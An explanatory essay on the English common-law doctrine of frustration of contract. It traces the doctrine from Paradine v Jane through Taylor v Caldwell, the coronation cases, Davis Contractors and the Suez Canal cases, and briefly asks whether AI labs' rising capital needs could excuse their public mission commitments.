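# Higher cost or a different obligation: when changed circumstances end a promise, and whether AI labs' need for capital qualifies

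## What is frustration of contract, and how did it arise?

Frustration is a rule of the common law, the body of law that English judges built up case by case and that countries such as the United States and Australia inherited. It ends a contract automatically when something happens after signing, through neither side's fault, that makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. Lawyers call this a supervening event, and it can be a fire, a death, a war or a new statute that forbids the work. The rule is a fairly late exception. For at least two centuries before 1863, English courts started from the position that parties must keep their promises even when circumstances change, and they still start there in most disputes.

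### The old rule

The classic statement of that position is *Paradine v. Jane*, a King's Bench case of 1647 that arose from the English Civil War. Paradine, a landlord, sued his tenant, Jane, for three years' unpaid rent. Jane answered that Prince Rupert had entered the land with a hostile army in July 1642, driven him off and kept him out until March 1646, so he had taken no profits from it in that time. Paradine demurred, meaning that he accepted the story for the sake of argument but said it was no defence. The court agreed. It also found some technical faults in Jane's plea, but added that Jane would owe the rent even if every soldier in the army had been an alien enemy.

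The judges gave two reasons. First, if a tempest destroys a house, the law excuses the tenant from his general duty to look after it, because the law created that duty and he could not prevent the storm. But a tenant who promised in the lease to repair the house must do so even if lightning burns it down, since he "might have provided against it by his contract". Second, a tenant keeps the unexpected profits of a good year, so he must also bear the unexpected losses of a bad one rather than pass them on to the landlord.

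Both reasons concern what lawyers now call risk allocation, meaning which party agreed, by the terms or the nature of the promise, to bear a given change. On the view in *Paradine*, the person who made the promise always bears it unless he wrote in an exception.

### The burnt music hall

The first real exception to the rule came from a dispute over a concert hall. On 27 May 1861, Caldwell and his partner agreed to let Taylor and his partner use the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for concerts on four days, at £100 a day. On 11 June, six days before the first concert, an accidental fire destroyed the hall. Taylor sued for the money he had spent on advertising and preparations. His counsel relied on *Paradine*, arguing that Caldwell had promised a hall and could have included a clause about fire.

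The Queen's Bench decided *Taylor v. Caldwell* on 6 May 1863. Mr Justice Blackburn, speaking for the court, first restated the old rule that someone who makes a positive contract must perform it or pay damages, even if performance has become "unexpectedly burthensome or even impossible". But he said that this rule applies only to absolute promises, and that some promises that sound absolute depend on an unwritten condition. If both parties must have known from the beginning that they could not carry out the contract unless a particular thing still existed when performance was due, the court will read in a condition that frees the promisor if the thing perishes first through no fault of his.

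Blackburn took his examples from Roman law and older English cases. If an author undertakes to write a book and dies before finishing it, his executors owe nothing. A man who promises to return a horse on request is likewise excused if the horse falls sick and dies before the request comes. The parties in these cases had not written an exception, but Blackburn thought that most people making such a bargain would have agreed to one if asked. The written agreement in Caldwell's case contained the words "God's will permitting", which gave his counsel an easier argument, but Blackburn did not use it. He treated the contract as silent about fire and decided the case on the general principle, which is why the judgment later mattered for other kinds of contract. Bodleian Libraries' *Happy and glorious (and, we hope, not frustrated)* (2023), a short history, dates the doctrine from this judgment.

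The court excused both sides, so Caldwell did not have to supply the hall and Taylor did not have to pay for it. Taylor could not recover what he had already spent.

Blackburn's exception was narrow. It applied when a thing had perished, and it left in place the old rule that a party is still bound when performance becomes "burthensome". If the hall had survived and the band had doubled its fee, Caldwell would have had to pay it.

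### The procession that did not pass

Forty years later the courts had to decide what happens when everything named in the contract survives and only the reason for it has gone. Edward VII's coronation processions were to pass along Pall Mall, in London, on 26 and 27 June 1902. Paul Krell had a flat at number 56A, and a notice in its windows advertised them as a place to watch the processions. C. S. Henry saw the notice, spoke to the housekeeper and agreed to take the rooms for the two days, though not the nights, for £75. He paid £25 at once, and the other £50 was due on 24 June. That morning it was announced that the processions would not take place on those days because the King was seriously ill. Henry refused to pay the balance, and Krell sued.

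Krell had a strong case. The flat had not burnt down, Henry could have used it on both days, and the two letters that made up the contract did not mention a coronation. Krell's counsel argued that the risk passed to Henry with the right to use the rooms, because from then on Krell could not let them to anyone else. He said that a ruling for Henry would make the landlord insure his customer against disappointment.

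The Court of Appeal nevertheless found for Henry in *Krell v. Henry* (1903). Lord Justice Vaughan Williams held that a court may look beyond the written words to the circumstances both parties recognised, and should then ask what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event prevented its performance, and whether the event was one the parties cannot reasonably be said to have contemplated when they made the contract. On the first question, he concluded from the notice in the window and the conversation with the housekeeper that Krell had offered the rooms, and Henry had taken them, as a place to watch a procession.

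The judge saw that this reasoning could be taken too far and tried to limit it with an example. A man hires a cab to take him to Epsom on Derby Day, at the inflated price of £10, and the race is called off. The contract stands, so the passenger can still insist on the drive and the cabman on his £10. The passenger wanted to see the Derby, and the cabman surely knew it and charged accordingly, but any other cab would have done as well, and the race was the passenger's own concern. Krell's rooms were different because their position on the route was what was being sold, "as much for the lessor as the hirer".

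One of the other two judges, Lord Justice Romer, concurred "with some doubt". He wondered whether the parties must have realized that a procession might be postponed or re-routed, and whether Henry had taken that risk. He concurred anyway because he did not think it right to differ from his colleagues on a question of fact.

His doubt seems better founded in light of *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton*, reported in 1903, which the same three judges decided the other way. The coronation celebrations were also to include a royal review of the fleet at Spithead, off Portsmouth. According to LawTeacher's *Herne Bay Steam Boat Co v Hutton* (2018), the company put its steamship *Cynthia* at Hutton's disposal on 28 and 29 June 1902, to take passengers to see the review and for a day's cruise round the fleet. The review was cancelled because of the King's illness, but the fleet stayed at Spithead.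 The court held that the contract had survived. Romer thought that sightseeing was the hirer's concern and not the shipowners'. Lord Justice Stirling pointed out that the voyage had two purposes, and that Hutton could still have offered the cruise and might have found passengers for it. Hutton bore the risk that his venture would become less valuable.

The two cases are awkward to reconcile because Hutton's contract expressly referred to the naval review, while Henry's letters did not mention the procession. Stirling explained the reference away as a description of the voyage. Mentioning a purpose in a contract is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make it the contract's foundation. The judges looked for a purpose that both parties shared and that had been completely defeated. The cases clearly differ on whether the purpose was completely defeated. They are closer than the judges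 acknowledged on whether it was shared, since a company that hires out a steamer for a naval review knows what the customer is paying for.

Later litigants have found *Krell* hard to rely on. In the High Court case *Canary Wharf (BP4) T1 Limited v European Medicines Agency* (2019), the agency argued that Brexit had frustrated the lease of its London offices, partly because a purpose it shared with its landlord had failed. Mr Justice Marcus Smith reviewed both coronation cases and rejected that argument, as Gatehouse Law's *And now for something completely different* recounts.

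### What the rule does to a contract

Modern lawyers combine these cases into one test. According to Wilkins, in *F is for Frustration*, a 2022 guide for the construction industry, a party who claims frustration must prove that an event after signing went beyond what the parties contemplated, that neither of them was at fault, and that the event made performance impossible, illegal or "radically different" from what they had anticipated. The phrase "radically different" comes from Lord Radcliffe's 1956 test.

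If a claim of frustration succeeds, the contract ended automatically when the event occurred. Neither party has to give notice, and neither can choose to keep the contract in force. In *Krell*, Vaughan Williams reasoned that if the King had died between the contract and the coronation, Henry could not have insisted on having the rooms. A party who pleads frustration therefore gives up its rights under the contract along with its duties.

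Frustration also ends both sides' future obligations entirely, and neither owes the other damages. A court does not use the doctrine to set a fairer price or to reduce the work to what the promisor can now afford. Henry did not pay a reduced rent for two days in a flat on an ordinary street, and Caldwell did not have to offer the gardens without the hall at a discount. In a dispute about cost, the party complaining usually wants better terms, but a judge can use frustration only to end the contract.

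At common law, as Wilkins explains, obligations that fell due before the event remained due, and a party who had paid in advance could recover the money only if he had received nothing in return. Henry at first claimed his £25 back, then dropped the claim. Parliament softened these rules with the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943. Money paid before the event is now recoverable, and money due but unpaid is no longer owed. A court may also order payment for a valuable benefit already received, or allow a party something for its expenses, where it considers that just. The Act did not change the all-or-nothing rule for future obligations.

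The requirement that neither party be at fault is stricter than it sounds. In *Lauritzen A/A v Wijsmuller BV*, Lord Justice Bingham said that the event must be one over which the parties "have no control". Wijsmuller, a specialist carrier, had agreed in July 1980 to bring a drilling rig from Japan to the Rotterdam area on either of two barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*, at its choice. It planned to use *Super Servant Two* and promised the other barge to different customers, but *Super Servant Two* sank in January 1981. The courts refused to find frustration, whether or not Wijsmuller's negligence had caused the sinking, because the other barge was still afloat and Wijsmuller could decide how to use it.

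### Writing the exception in advance

Wijsmuller's second argument rested on a force majeure clause, a contract term listing events that excuse performance. The judges in *Paradine* told Jane he should have obtained this kind of provision. Wijsmuller's clause, which the Court of Appeal set out in *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmuller B.V.* (1990), allowed it to cancel in the event of war, strikes, the closure of the Suez or Panama Canal, scarcity of fuel, or "abnormal increases" in prices and wages, among much else. It was enough that such an event might reasonably impede or delay performance.

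That clause differs from frustration in each of its features. Higher prices can trigger it because the parties agreed that they should. It gives one named party an option, whereas frustration ends the contract for both parties whether or not they want it to. Such a clause can also specify what happens to the money, as this one did. Wilkins adds that a clause detailed enough to deal fully with an event can displace the general doctrine for that event, leaving the parties with only the terms they wrote.

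Courts do not always read force majeure clauses generously. Bingham noted that the clause let only Wijsmuller cancel the contract, at no cost to itself and whatever the other side lost. He conceded that its wording was wide enough to cover accidents Wijsmuller had carelessly caused. But nearly everything on its list lay outside a carrier's control, so he confined the right to cancel to events that reasonable care could not have prevented. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, a note on the case in a maritime law journal, presents the case as proof of how narrow frustration is and how much a well-drafted clause is worth.

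American law divides what English lawyers call frustration into two doctrines. Frustration of purpose covers the *Krell* situation, where performance is possible but no longer serves the purpose both parties had for it. Impracticability, the other branch, can excuse performance that is still possible but only at extreme and unreasonable cost. On its face, that is a broader excuse than anything in *Taylor*.

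The companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, usually called AI labs, have made public promises about what they exist to do and how they will do it. Some now say that their mission takes far more money than they foresaw, and that they had to change their structure or their commitments to raise it. Is that a rise in cost, which the old rule leaves with whoever made the promise, or has the obligation itself become a different one? A public mission is usually not a contract, so a court would not ordinarily apply frustration to it. The doctrine can still serve as a standard of judgement, because judges have long had to decide which changes of circumstance are a good reason for not doing what one said. A lab that fails this test has not necessarily broken the law.

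## What did Davis Contractors decide about a job that cost more than its price?

Early in 1946 the council of Fareham, in Hampshire, invited builders to quote for new houses. Davis Contractors, a London firm, offered to build 78 of them in eight months for £92,425. The firm built every house, but the work took 22 months and it claimed more than the agreed price. The dispute reached the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. English judges still use the wording of the judgment, *Davis Contractors Ltd v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), to decide whether a change of circumstances has ended a contract.

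### The eight-month job

The firm foresaw the risk of shortages and said in a covering letter sent with its tender on 18 March 1946 that the offer was "subject to adequate supplies of material and labour being available". Negotiations followed, and the formal contract of 9 July did not list the letter among its documents. The contract had no clause on a shortage of workers, though it did allocate some other risks. An escalator clause let the price rise with wages and the cost of certain materials, the surveyor could allow extra time for strikes, and the firm owed £5 a week for each house it finished late.

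Skilled men were scarce throughout because the army released them more slowly than expected, according to Hiller's *Frustration of Contract* (1958), an Australian case note. Bricks, timber and plumbing supplies also ran short, and there was an exceptionally long frost in the first winter. The firm finished in May 1948, having spent £115,233. The council paid £94,424, the contract price with the agreed adjustments, so the firm spent about 22% more than it received. Its counsel told the judges that builders' profit margins were around 5%, which makes the shortfall more than four times a builder's normal profit on a job of that size.

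An arbitrator blamed the firm for part of the overrun. He put the unavoidable extra cost at £17,651, which he later reduced slightly, and decided that the council should pay it. He reasoned that both sides had signed on the basis that there would be enough labour and materials, and that this basis no longer existed.

Frustration ends a contract and does not reprice it, but it could still entitle the builder to more money after the work was finished. If the contract had ended partway through, the firm had built the remaining houses without a contract and could ask for a reasonable price for its work, a claim called *quantum meruit* ("as much as he deserved"). The council conceded that it would owe the extra money if the contract had ended at any point during the work.

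The firm also had a precedent in *Bush v. Whitehaven Port and Town Trustees* (1888). A contractor had agreed to lay a water main in Cumberland for £1,300, but the trustees gave him the site months late, which turned a summer job into a winter one. The courts let him recover an extra £600. If *Bush* was good law on frustration, a builder whose job became much more expensive could escape his fixed price.

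### Why the judges refused

All five judges, known as Law Lords, decided for the council. They quickly dismissed the argument about the letter, because the firm had proposed a condition in it, the council had not accepted that condition, and the firm had then signed a contract without it. They also said that *Bush* should not be treated as an authority on frustration. The official Law Reports had never printed the case, which survived in Hudson's textbook on building contracts. Lord Radcliffe said that the editors who ignored it "showed a sounder judgment than Mr. Hudson, who enshrined it".

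Radcliffe treated frustration as a question of law, which allowed the Lords to overrule an arbitrator who knew the building trade better than they did. On his account, a court first works out what the parties undertook by reading the contract's terms in light of the circumstances in which they made it. It then considers what has happened since and what performance would now involve. Under this radical-change test, frustration occurs only if the new circumstances would make performance "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract".

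Radcliffe added that hardship, inconvenience and material loss do not end a contract by themselves. There must also be "such a change in the significance of the obligation" that the promisor would be doing something different from what he agreed to do.

Two facts decided the case for Radcliffe. First, the parties had the possibility of a labour shortage "before their eyes" in the uncertain conditions after the war and could have written a term about it. Second, the council had set a deadline and protected itself against delay with the penalty and a guarantee bond, while the firm had set its own price. Radcliffe thought any such price must include an allowance for the obvious risks of delay. He had "much sympathy" for the firm, but he thought that if an unfair price were enough to end a contract, nobody could rely on a vast range of ordinary contracts. In his view, builders who wanted protection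 should put explicit conditions into their fixed-price contracts.

Lord Reid reached the same result by asking whether the contract, properly read, was wide enough to apply to the new situation. A builder who works for a definite sum "takes the risk of the cost being greater or less than he expected". The contract allowed for extra time, so the council had accepted some risk of delay, but not the risk of what the delay would cost the firm.

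The firm's strongest point was the arbitrator's finding that both sides had expected enough labour, but the Law Lords thought it proved very little. Viscount Simonds agreed that the firm and the council had shared the expectation, but said it did not follow that "disappointed expectations lead to frustrated contracts". Lord Somervell said that every contract for future work rests on expectations, so it would be absurd if the contract ended whenever one of them failed. The firm had also offered evidence that it based its forecast on government statements about the supply of skilled labour. Somervell doubted that a court could admit this evidence and thought it made no difference anyway. Someone who makes a promise based on a forecast has to decide whether to bear the risk that the forecast is wrong, and if he will not, he should refuse to sign without a clause covering that risk.

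### Degree and kind

Reid summarized the case by saying that the work turned out "more onerous" but "never became a job of a different kind". The delay was greater in degree than the parties expected, and nothing new or unforeseeable had caused it.

By contrast, the House of Lords held in an earlier building case, *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr & Co.*, that the contract had ended, even though it allowed extra time for difficulties "howsoever occasioned". The contractors had agreed in July 1914 to build a reservoir for London's Metropolitan Water Board within six years. In February 1916 the Minister of Munitions ordered them to stop work and to disperse and sell their plant. If they resumed, they would have to work without their old plant and under different conditions, quite possibly at different prices. Lord Dunedin said this would amount to a new contract. Hiller argues that the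 Law Lords in *Davis* took Dunedin's idea, which textbook writers had confined to wartime interference by the government, and made it the general rule, although none of them mentioned *Dick, Kerr*.

Davis Contractors and Dick, Kerr both faced long delays and extra expense, but the government forbade Dick, Kerr to do the work, while Davis Contractors went on building the same houses on the same site with too few men.

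The line between degree and kind is less clear than Reid's phrase suggests. The firm's counsel argued that if a shortage had stretched the work to five years, any businessman would have called it a different project, even though no one could have blamed a catastrophe. Reid partly agreed, accepting that delay could be "of a character so different from anything contemplated" that the contract would end. A big enough difference of degree can therefore become a difference of kind, at least for delay. Reid did not say whether cost alone could ever have the same effect.

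### On what date did the contract end?

The Law Lords asked the firm's counsel when the contract had ended, and they replied that they could not name a time. Lord Morton thought this answer was correct and inevitable, and that it defeated the firm's case. In his view, a court can find frustration only if it can name a date by which the contract had ceased to bind the parties.

Frustration ends a contract automatically, so if it had happened here, the firm could have left the site from that moment and, as its own counsel admitted, the council could have ordered it off. Neither side behaved as though this were possible. The firm asked for more money from about ten months into the work but kept building, and the council kept insisting on the contract price. Simonds quoted an older ruling that rights "ought not to be left in suspense", and thought it made nonsense of the doctrine for a builder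 to finish the job and only then argue that a 22-month project is not the same as an eight-month one.

The council's counsel made another argument, which deserved more attention than the judges gave it. He said that, on the firm's own account, labour had been scarce when the parties signed and had stayed scarce, and the hoped-for improvement had not come. If that is right, there was no supervening event, and the parties were merely wrong about the future. The firm replied that the continued absence of many men is also an event, and that a government's failure to supply workers can stop a project as surely as an order forbidding their use.

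Reid did not rule out frustration by gradual change, but said he would first ask when it occurred. He looked for a time when the firm could have told the council that the contract was over and any further work needed a new one, and found none "from first to last". When a promise becomes more expensive every year, there will usually be no such time. An AI lab that says its mission slowly came to need far more money than it foresaw is describing this kind of change. As a standard of judgement, though not as a rule of law, it is fair to put Reid's question to a lab and ask when it became entitled to say that the old promise no longer applied, and whether it said so then.

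### What the parties would have agreed

Before 1956 most judges explained frustration as an implied term, an idea that came from Mr Justice Blackburn's reasoning in the music-hall case. Lord Loreburn gave the best-known version in 1916, saying that a court should ask whether the parties, had they thought of the event, would have said as sensible men, "if that happens, of course, it is all over between us".

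Reid did not believe that they would have. He mentioned a House of Lords decision that a seaman's wages, payable to his wife, stopped when the outbreak of war trapped his ship in Germany. No reasonable seaman would readily have agreed to that beforehand. He also borrowed another judge's example of a milkman who fails to deliver because a tiger has escaped from a travelling menagerie. The milkman may well have an excuse, but it is silly to base it on an unwritten clause reading "tiger days excepted". Hiller makes the same objection about *Krell v. Henry*. The owner of a room on the coronation route could have found plenty of customers to pay for the chance of a procession, so he would have refused a term that gave the money back.

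Radcliffe found it logically difficult to see how people could have provided, even by implication, for something they neither expected nor foresaw. Judges had tried to answer this by asking what fair and reasonable people would have agreed in the parties' place. Radcliffe said that this turns the real parties into "disembodied spirits", and that the spokesman for the fair and reasonable man "is and must be the court itself". He thought it simpler to say that the court applies an objective rule of law to the obligations the parties took on.

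He kept part of the old theory. He still thought Loreburn had given the best expression of the general idea, and he relied on Loreburn's words that the parties "must have made" their bargain on a particular footing. He also thought that the two theories normally lead to the same result. But under the objective rule, a promisor gains nothing by proving that he would never have signed had he known what was coming.

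An objective rule also does not let a judge release people from a contract whenever the result seems harsh. Lord Wright and others had argued before 1956 that courts were really imposing a just solution. Reid rejected this, adopting an earlier statement that a contract stops binding because it does not apply to the new situation, not because the court thinks it fair to change the terms. Hiller thinks a little of the just-solution theory survived. Radcliffe had said there must be a change in the obligation "as well" as hardship, which may mean hardship can tip a borderline case.

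### How later courts use the test

The Law Lords applied the radical-change test again in *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH* (1962), which concerned goods due to travel through the Suez Canal. They returned to the doctrine in *National Carriers Ltd v Panalpina (Northern) Ltd* (decided in 1980, usually cited as 1981), a dispute over a warehouse in Hull. Panalpina had leased the warehouse for ten years from January 1974. Lorries could reach it by only one street, which the city council closed in May 1979 because a derelict building there had become dangerous. The closure was likely to last about 20 months, during which the warehouse would be useless for the only purpose the lease allowed. Panalpina stopped paying rent and argued that the lease had ended.

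The Law Lords took the case partly to settle whether frustration can ever apply to a lease, and most of them thought that in rare cases it can. They all agreed that Panalpina did not even have an arguable claim, because the interruption was temporary and about three years of the lease would remain when the street reopened. Lord Simon restated the doctrine in words that judges now quote beside Radcliffe's. The event must so significantly change "the nature (not merely the expense or onerousness)" of the remaining rights or duties that it would be unjust to hold the parties to the literal terms.

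Simon's mention of injustice left open how much weight fairness should have. The Court of Appeal gave the fullest answer in *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ Worldwide Salvage Towage Ltd* (2007), known as *The Sea Angel*. Tsavliris, a salvage company, hired the *Sea Angel* for 20 days in 2003 to help unload the *Tasman Spirit*, a stricken tanker off Pakistan. With three days of the hire left, the port authority refused to release the ship because it wanted security for the pollution the tanker had caused. By mid-October Tsavliris had lost five weeks, and lawyers expected a court order for the ship's release to take at least four to six more. Tsavliris said the contract had ended because the delay was so much longer than the time remaining.

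Lord Justice Rix, who gave the judgment, called that comparison "only the starting point". The *Sea Angel* had already finished the job Tsavliris hired her for, so the dispute was only about who should pay for the wait. Under a hire of this kind, the hirer pays until he returns the ship. Salvors also knew that port authorities sometimes detain their vessels, and the industry's standard terms provided for it. When the trial judge asked Tsavliris's managing director whether this was a risk of the business, he answered, "Oh, definitely". He had also expected negotiations might take three months, and had not thought then that such a delay would end the hire.

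Rix said a court should weigh the contract's terms and background, what the parties knew and expected about risk when they made it, the nature of the event, and what they could reasonably predict about performance afterwards. No single fact automatically establishes or excludes frustration. Foreseeability is only one factor, because nearly everything is foreseeable to some degree. Even a strike that the contract mentions can end the contract if the strike lasts so long that it goes beyond the risk the parties accepted.

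Rix also said that judges must measure the result against the demands of justice, which can weigh against releasing a party. Frustration can reverse the contract's division of risk, and in this case it would have made the shipowner bear a delay that the contract put on the hirer. Rix agreed that courts have no general power to release people from hardship. He noted that Radcliffe's Latin tag, *Non haec in foedera veni* ("It was not this that I promised to do"), comes from the speech in Virgil's *Aeneid* in which Aeneas excuses himself for leaving Dido, and he found it ironic that a "shabby excuse" had become the doctrine's watchword.

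Later rulings have followed *Davis Contractors*. In *CTI Group Inc v Transclear SA* (2008), the Court of Appeal again required performance to be "fundamentally different" from what the parties had contemplated, according to New Law Journal's digest, *Contract* (2008). The High Court started from the orthodox test in *Into Nominee One Limited v Study Group UK Limited* (2026), according to a summary by the law firm Watson Farley & Williams. The tenant of a building let for education argued that fire-safety defects and new legislation had ended its lease. The court rejected this argument because the contract had already put the risk of hidden defects on the tenant. Frustration does not move a risk that the contract has already allocated, as the law firm DWF explains in *fire safety defects v frustration*.

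### Is "radically different" a test at all?

A sceptic can say that "radically different" is only what judges call a performance once they have decided to excuse it. Radcliffe's statement that a court "must act upon a general impression of what its rule requires" gives this view some support. The answer also seems to depend on how the promise is described. Davis Contractors did what it promised if it promised 78 houses, but not if it promised an eight-month project at an eight-month price. The Canadian scholar McCamus, in *A Modern Restatement*, agrees that the judges gave "very little direct guidance" on how to read a contract for this purpose.

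He replies that the cases make sense as decisions about who bears a risk, even though judges rarely say so. A court asks whether the contract, properly read, puts the risk of the event on the party who wants to be excused. If it does, that party stays bound. If it puts the risk on the other side or on neither, frustration may apply. He can quote Lord Roskill, who said in *National Carriers* that the doctrine is mainly about "who must take the risk". He also draws a rough rule from *Davis* that a promisor bears difficulties that are normal or even somewhat abnormal in his trade, but perhaps not utterly abnormal ones.

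This reply deals with the problem of description fairly well. The contract in *Davis* set a weekly penalty for late houses, so it plainly covered late houses, and "an eight-month project" cannot have been the whole of what the firm promised. The escalator clause supports the same conclusion, because it shows that the parties had considered rising costs and passed only some of them to the council. The reply is weaker when a promise has no such terms. Rix conceded that the allocation of risk can depend on things as hard to define as "the contemplation of the parties", and a judge with only that to go on is again relying on something like a general impression. A public pledge usually has no price, penalty or escalator clause, so anyone applying the test to one has to rely on what the promisor knew at the time and what kind of promise it was.

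## Why did the closing of the Suez Canal not release sellers and shipowners?

A few months after Davis Contractors lost in the House of Lords, the closing of the Suez Canal disrupted a large number of contracts at once. Egypt nationalised the company that ran the canal on 26 July 1956. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, British and French forces followed within days, and on 2 November the Egyptian government blocked the canal with sunken ships. Until it reopened in April 1957, ships sailing between Europe and the Indian Ocean had to go round Africa by the Cape of Good Hope, which took longer and cost more.

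Many sellers and shipowners had fixed their prices before the closure, and some asked courts in London and the United States to rule that their contracts had ended. Unlike the builder, they could name the date when circumstances changed. The courts had to decide whether a longer, more expensive voyage was a different thing from what the parties had agreed to.

### Three hundred tons of groundnuts

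On 4 October 1956 Tsakiroglou, a trading firm in Khartoum, agreed to sell 300 tons of Sudanese groundnuts to Noblee Thorl of Hamburg for £50 a ton, for shipment in November or December. Their dispute reached the House of Lords as *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH*. The sale was c.i.f. ("cost, insurance, freight"), meaning that the price included the goods, their insurance and the freight to Hamburg. The buyers' counsel pointed out that anyone who sells on these terms for a future date is speculating on freight rates. If rates fall, the seller keeps the difference.

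By 1 November the sellers had the nuts in warehouses at Port Sudan, on the Red Sea, and had booked space on one of four ships due to call there between 10 November and 26 December. The shipping company cancelled the bookings on 4 November. The sellers treated the sale as cancelled and never shipped the nuts.

Trade arbitrators found that the sellers could have shipped the nuts round the Cape in either month. That route to Hamburg was 11,137 miles long, against 4,386 through the canal, and normally took about seven weeks instead of three. Freight through the canal had been £7 10s a ton. The shipping lines added a surcharge for the Cape of 25% from 10 November and 100% from 13 December, so the sellers would have paid at most £15 a ton. The extra £7 10s was 15% of the price of the nuts, or £2,250 on the whole cargo. Shipping before 13 December would have added less than £2 a ton, or about £560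 in all.

Refusing to ship cost the sellers two and a half times the largest possible increase in their freight bill. By January groundnuts for Hamburg were selling at £68 15s a ton, and an umpire ordered the sellers to pay £5,625, the difference between that price and the contract price of £50 on 300 tons. If they had been released, they could have sold the nuts in their warehouse at the new price. None of the Law Lords accused them of wanting this, but Lord Reid noted that if the market had fallen, the buyers might have been the ones to claim that the contract was over.

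### What the sellers had promised

The sellers in *Tsakiroglou* lost before the umpire, the trade association's board of appeal, the High Court, the Court of Appeal and all five Law Lords. Their main difficulty was that the contract did not mention a route. The arbitrators had found that both sides expected the nuts to go through Suez, so the sellers' counsel asked the court to imply the words "via Suez" into the contract. Viscount Simonds saw no ground for doing so. The term would assume that both sides, if asked, would have agreed not to ship the nuts at all if the canal became impassable, but the buyers presumably wanted the nuts and might already have resold them. He said that freight charges go up and down, and that if the parties do not protect themselves against a change, "the loss must lie where it falls".

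Eustace Roskill, later a Law Lord who sat in *National Carriers*, made a cleverer argument for the sellers. When a contract doesn't specify a route, the seller must normally use the usual and customary one, which in October was the canal. Roskill argued that a seller who sent nuts round Africa before 2 November would have broken the contract, so the same voyage could not become compulsory the next day.

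The Law Lords replied that a court should ask which route is usual when the seller ships, not when he signs. Lord Reid thought that Roskill's view would end a contract whenever the usual route closed, even if the change hardly mattered to anyone, and so would in effect add the old route to a contract that had left it out. Lord Radcliffe treated the "usual route" as only one example of what merchants would regard as reasonable. He said that a man who habitually leaves his house by the front door "would hardly be excused for not leaving by the back" if the front door were stuck.

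The remaining question was frustration, which the Law Lords decided by the radical-change test from *Davis Contractors*. Simonds asked what the longer voyage would have changed for each side. He found no evidence that the buyers cared about the route. They had agreed to accept nuts shipped on any day in a two-month period, nothing suggested that the nuts would spoil from crossing the equator twice, and there was no seasonal market to miss. The sellers had to find a ship, pay the freight and insurance, and hand over the documents, but they did not have to make the voyage themselves. They could still do all of this, at greater expense. Simonds accepted that the sellers' profit might shrink or disappear, but said it "hardly needs reasserting that an increase of expense is not a ground of frustration".

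Roskill did not claim that the freight alone was enough to release the sellers, and Reid left open what would happen if the freight had reached an "astronomical figure". The Law Lords also made clear that the Cape route was acceptable for this cargo but might not be for another. Lord Hodson mentioned goods that could not survive the longer route, and buyers who needed delivery by a date that ships could meet only by using the canal.

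The sellers also had a force majeure clause, but the Law Lords held that it did not apply. It covered "blockade or war" and any force majeure "preventing the shipment", and it cancelled the contract if the obstacle lasted more than two months beyond the agreed period. The Law Lords took "shipment" to mean putting the nuts on a vessel bound for Hamburg, which the sellers could have done throughout. A clause that listed the closure of the canal by name, like the one used by Wijsmuller, the rig carrier, would probably have released Tsakiroglou.

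### The judges who saw a different voyage

Roskill's argument had already succeeded once. In *Carapanayoti v Green* (1958), on nearly identical facts, Mr Justice McNair held that a c.i.f. seller of Sudanese produce was released from the contract. He agreed that the contract contained no promise to use Suez and that the time of shipment was what mattered. But he thought that an open canal was a fundamental assumption of both parties, and that neither could have imagined, when they signed, an obligation to make an emergency voyage round the Cape. Another High Court judge, Mr Justice Ashworth, refused to follow him in a case with indistinguishable facts. The Law Lords overruled *Carapanayoti* in *Tsakiroglou*, though Simonds was visibly reluctant because McNair knew commercial law so well.

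Lord Guest thought McNair was wrong to judge the sellers' duty at the date of the contract after saying that it should be judged at the date of shipment. That criticism is hard to accept as Guest put it, because the radical-change test always compares what a promisor must do now with what he undertook earlier. McNair therefore had to look back at the contract. Simonds had a better objection, that McNair had treated a contract of sale as if it were a contract to carry goods. The voyage had changed a great deal, but the sellers had not promised to make it.

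Shipowners do promise to make voyages, so this answer did not settle their cases. *Contract Frustrated* (Furmston, 1961) records that on 18 October 1956 a French-Tunisian shipping company chartered out its ship *Massalia* to load iron ore in India and carry it "with all convenient speed" to Genoa. The charter also required the captain to telegraph "on passing Suez Canal", according to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Societe Franco-Tunisienne d'Armement v. Sidermar S.p.A* (1960). Mr Justice Pearson held that the use of the canal was a term of this contract and that the Cape route made it a fundamentally different voyage, so the charter had ended. The ship had nevertheless carried the ore round the Cape, and its owners wanted a reasonable rate for that voyage.

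The cost of carrying the ore had risen about 46%, from 134 shillings a ton to 195, according to the American judge J. Skelly Wright's 1966 judgment on the same closure, *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States of America*. As a share of the contract price, this increase was much larger than the 15% in the groundnut case, even though freight for the groundnuts had doubled. The shipowner's price was entirely freight, whereas most of what the groundnut sellers charged was for the nuts.

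The Law Lords left Pearson's decision alone because it concerned carriage, not sale. Wright later pointed out an awkward result of letting both rulings stand, which was that a c.i.f. seller might have to ship goods by the Cape even though the shipowner he had already hired was entitled to refuse the trip.

The Court of Appeal resolved the difficulty in November 1963 in a case usually called *The Eugenia*, published in The Law Reports as *Ocean Tramp Tankers Corporation v. V/O Sovfracht* (1964). Sovfracht had hired the *Eugenia* for a trip from Genoa to the Black Sea and then to India with iron and steel. The contract forbade Sovfracht to take the ship into a war zone without the owners' consent, but it sent the ship into the canal, where the closure trapped it. Sovfracht could not rely on the ship being trapped, because that was its own fault. It argued instead that the ship would have had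 to go round the Cape even if it had stayed out of the canal, and that this made the venture a different one.

An arbitrator rejected that argument and a High Court judge accepted it. The Court of Appeal agreed with the arbitrator and, according to Wright, expressly overruled Pearson's decision. The trip from Genoa would have taken 138 days round the Cape instead of 108 through the canal, an increase of 28%, and the delay would not have harmed the cargo. Lord Denning said that greater expense is not enough and that "it must be positively unjust to hold the parties bound". He also said that a foreseen event can frustrate a contract. These parties had feared this closure and failed to agree on a clause about it, but he thought the doctrine could still have applied if the change had been great enough.

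The 28% figure depends on where the count begins. Denning counted the whole hire from Genoa, including the leg to the Black Sea, which the closure did not affect. If he had started when the loaded ship left the Black Sea for India, the same 30 extra days would have been a larger fraction of a shorter voyage. His starting point is defensible because Sovfracht had hired the ship for the whole trip, but a party who wants a change to look radical will try to start the count later.

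### A cargo of wheat for Iran

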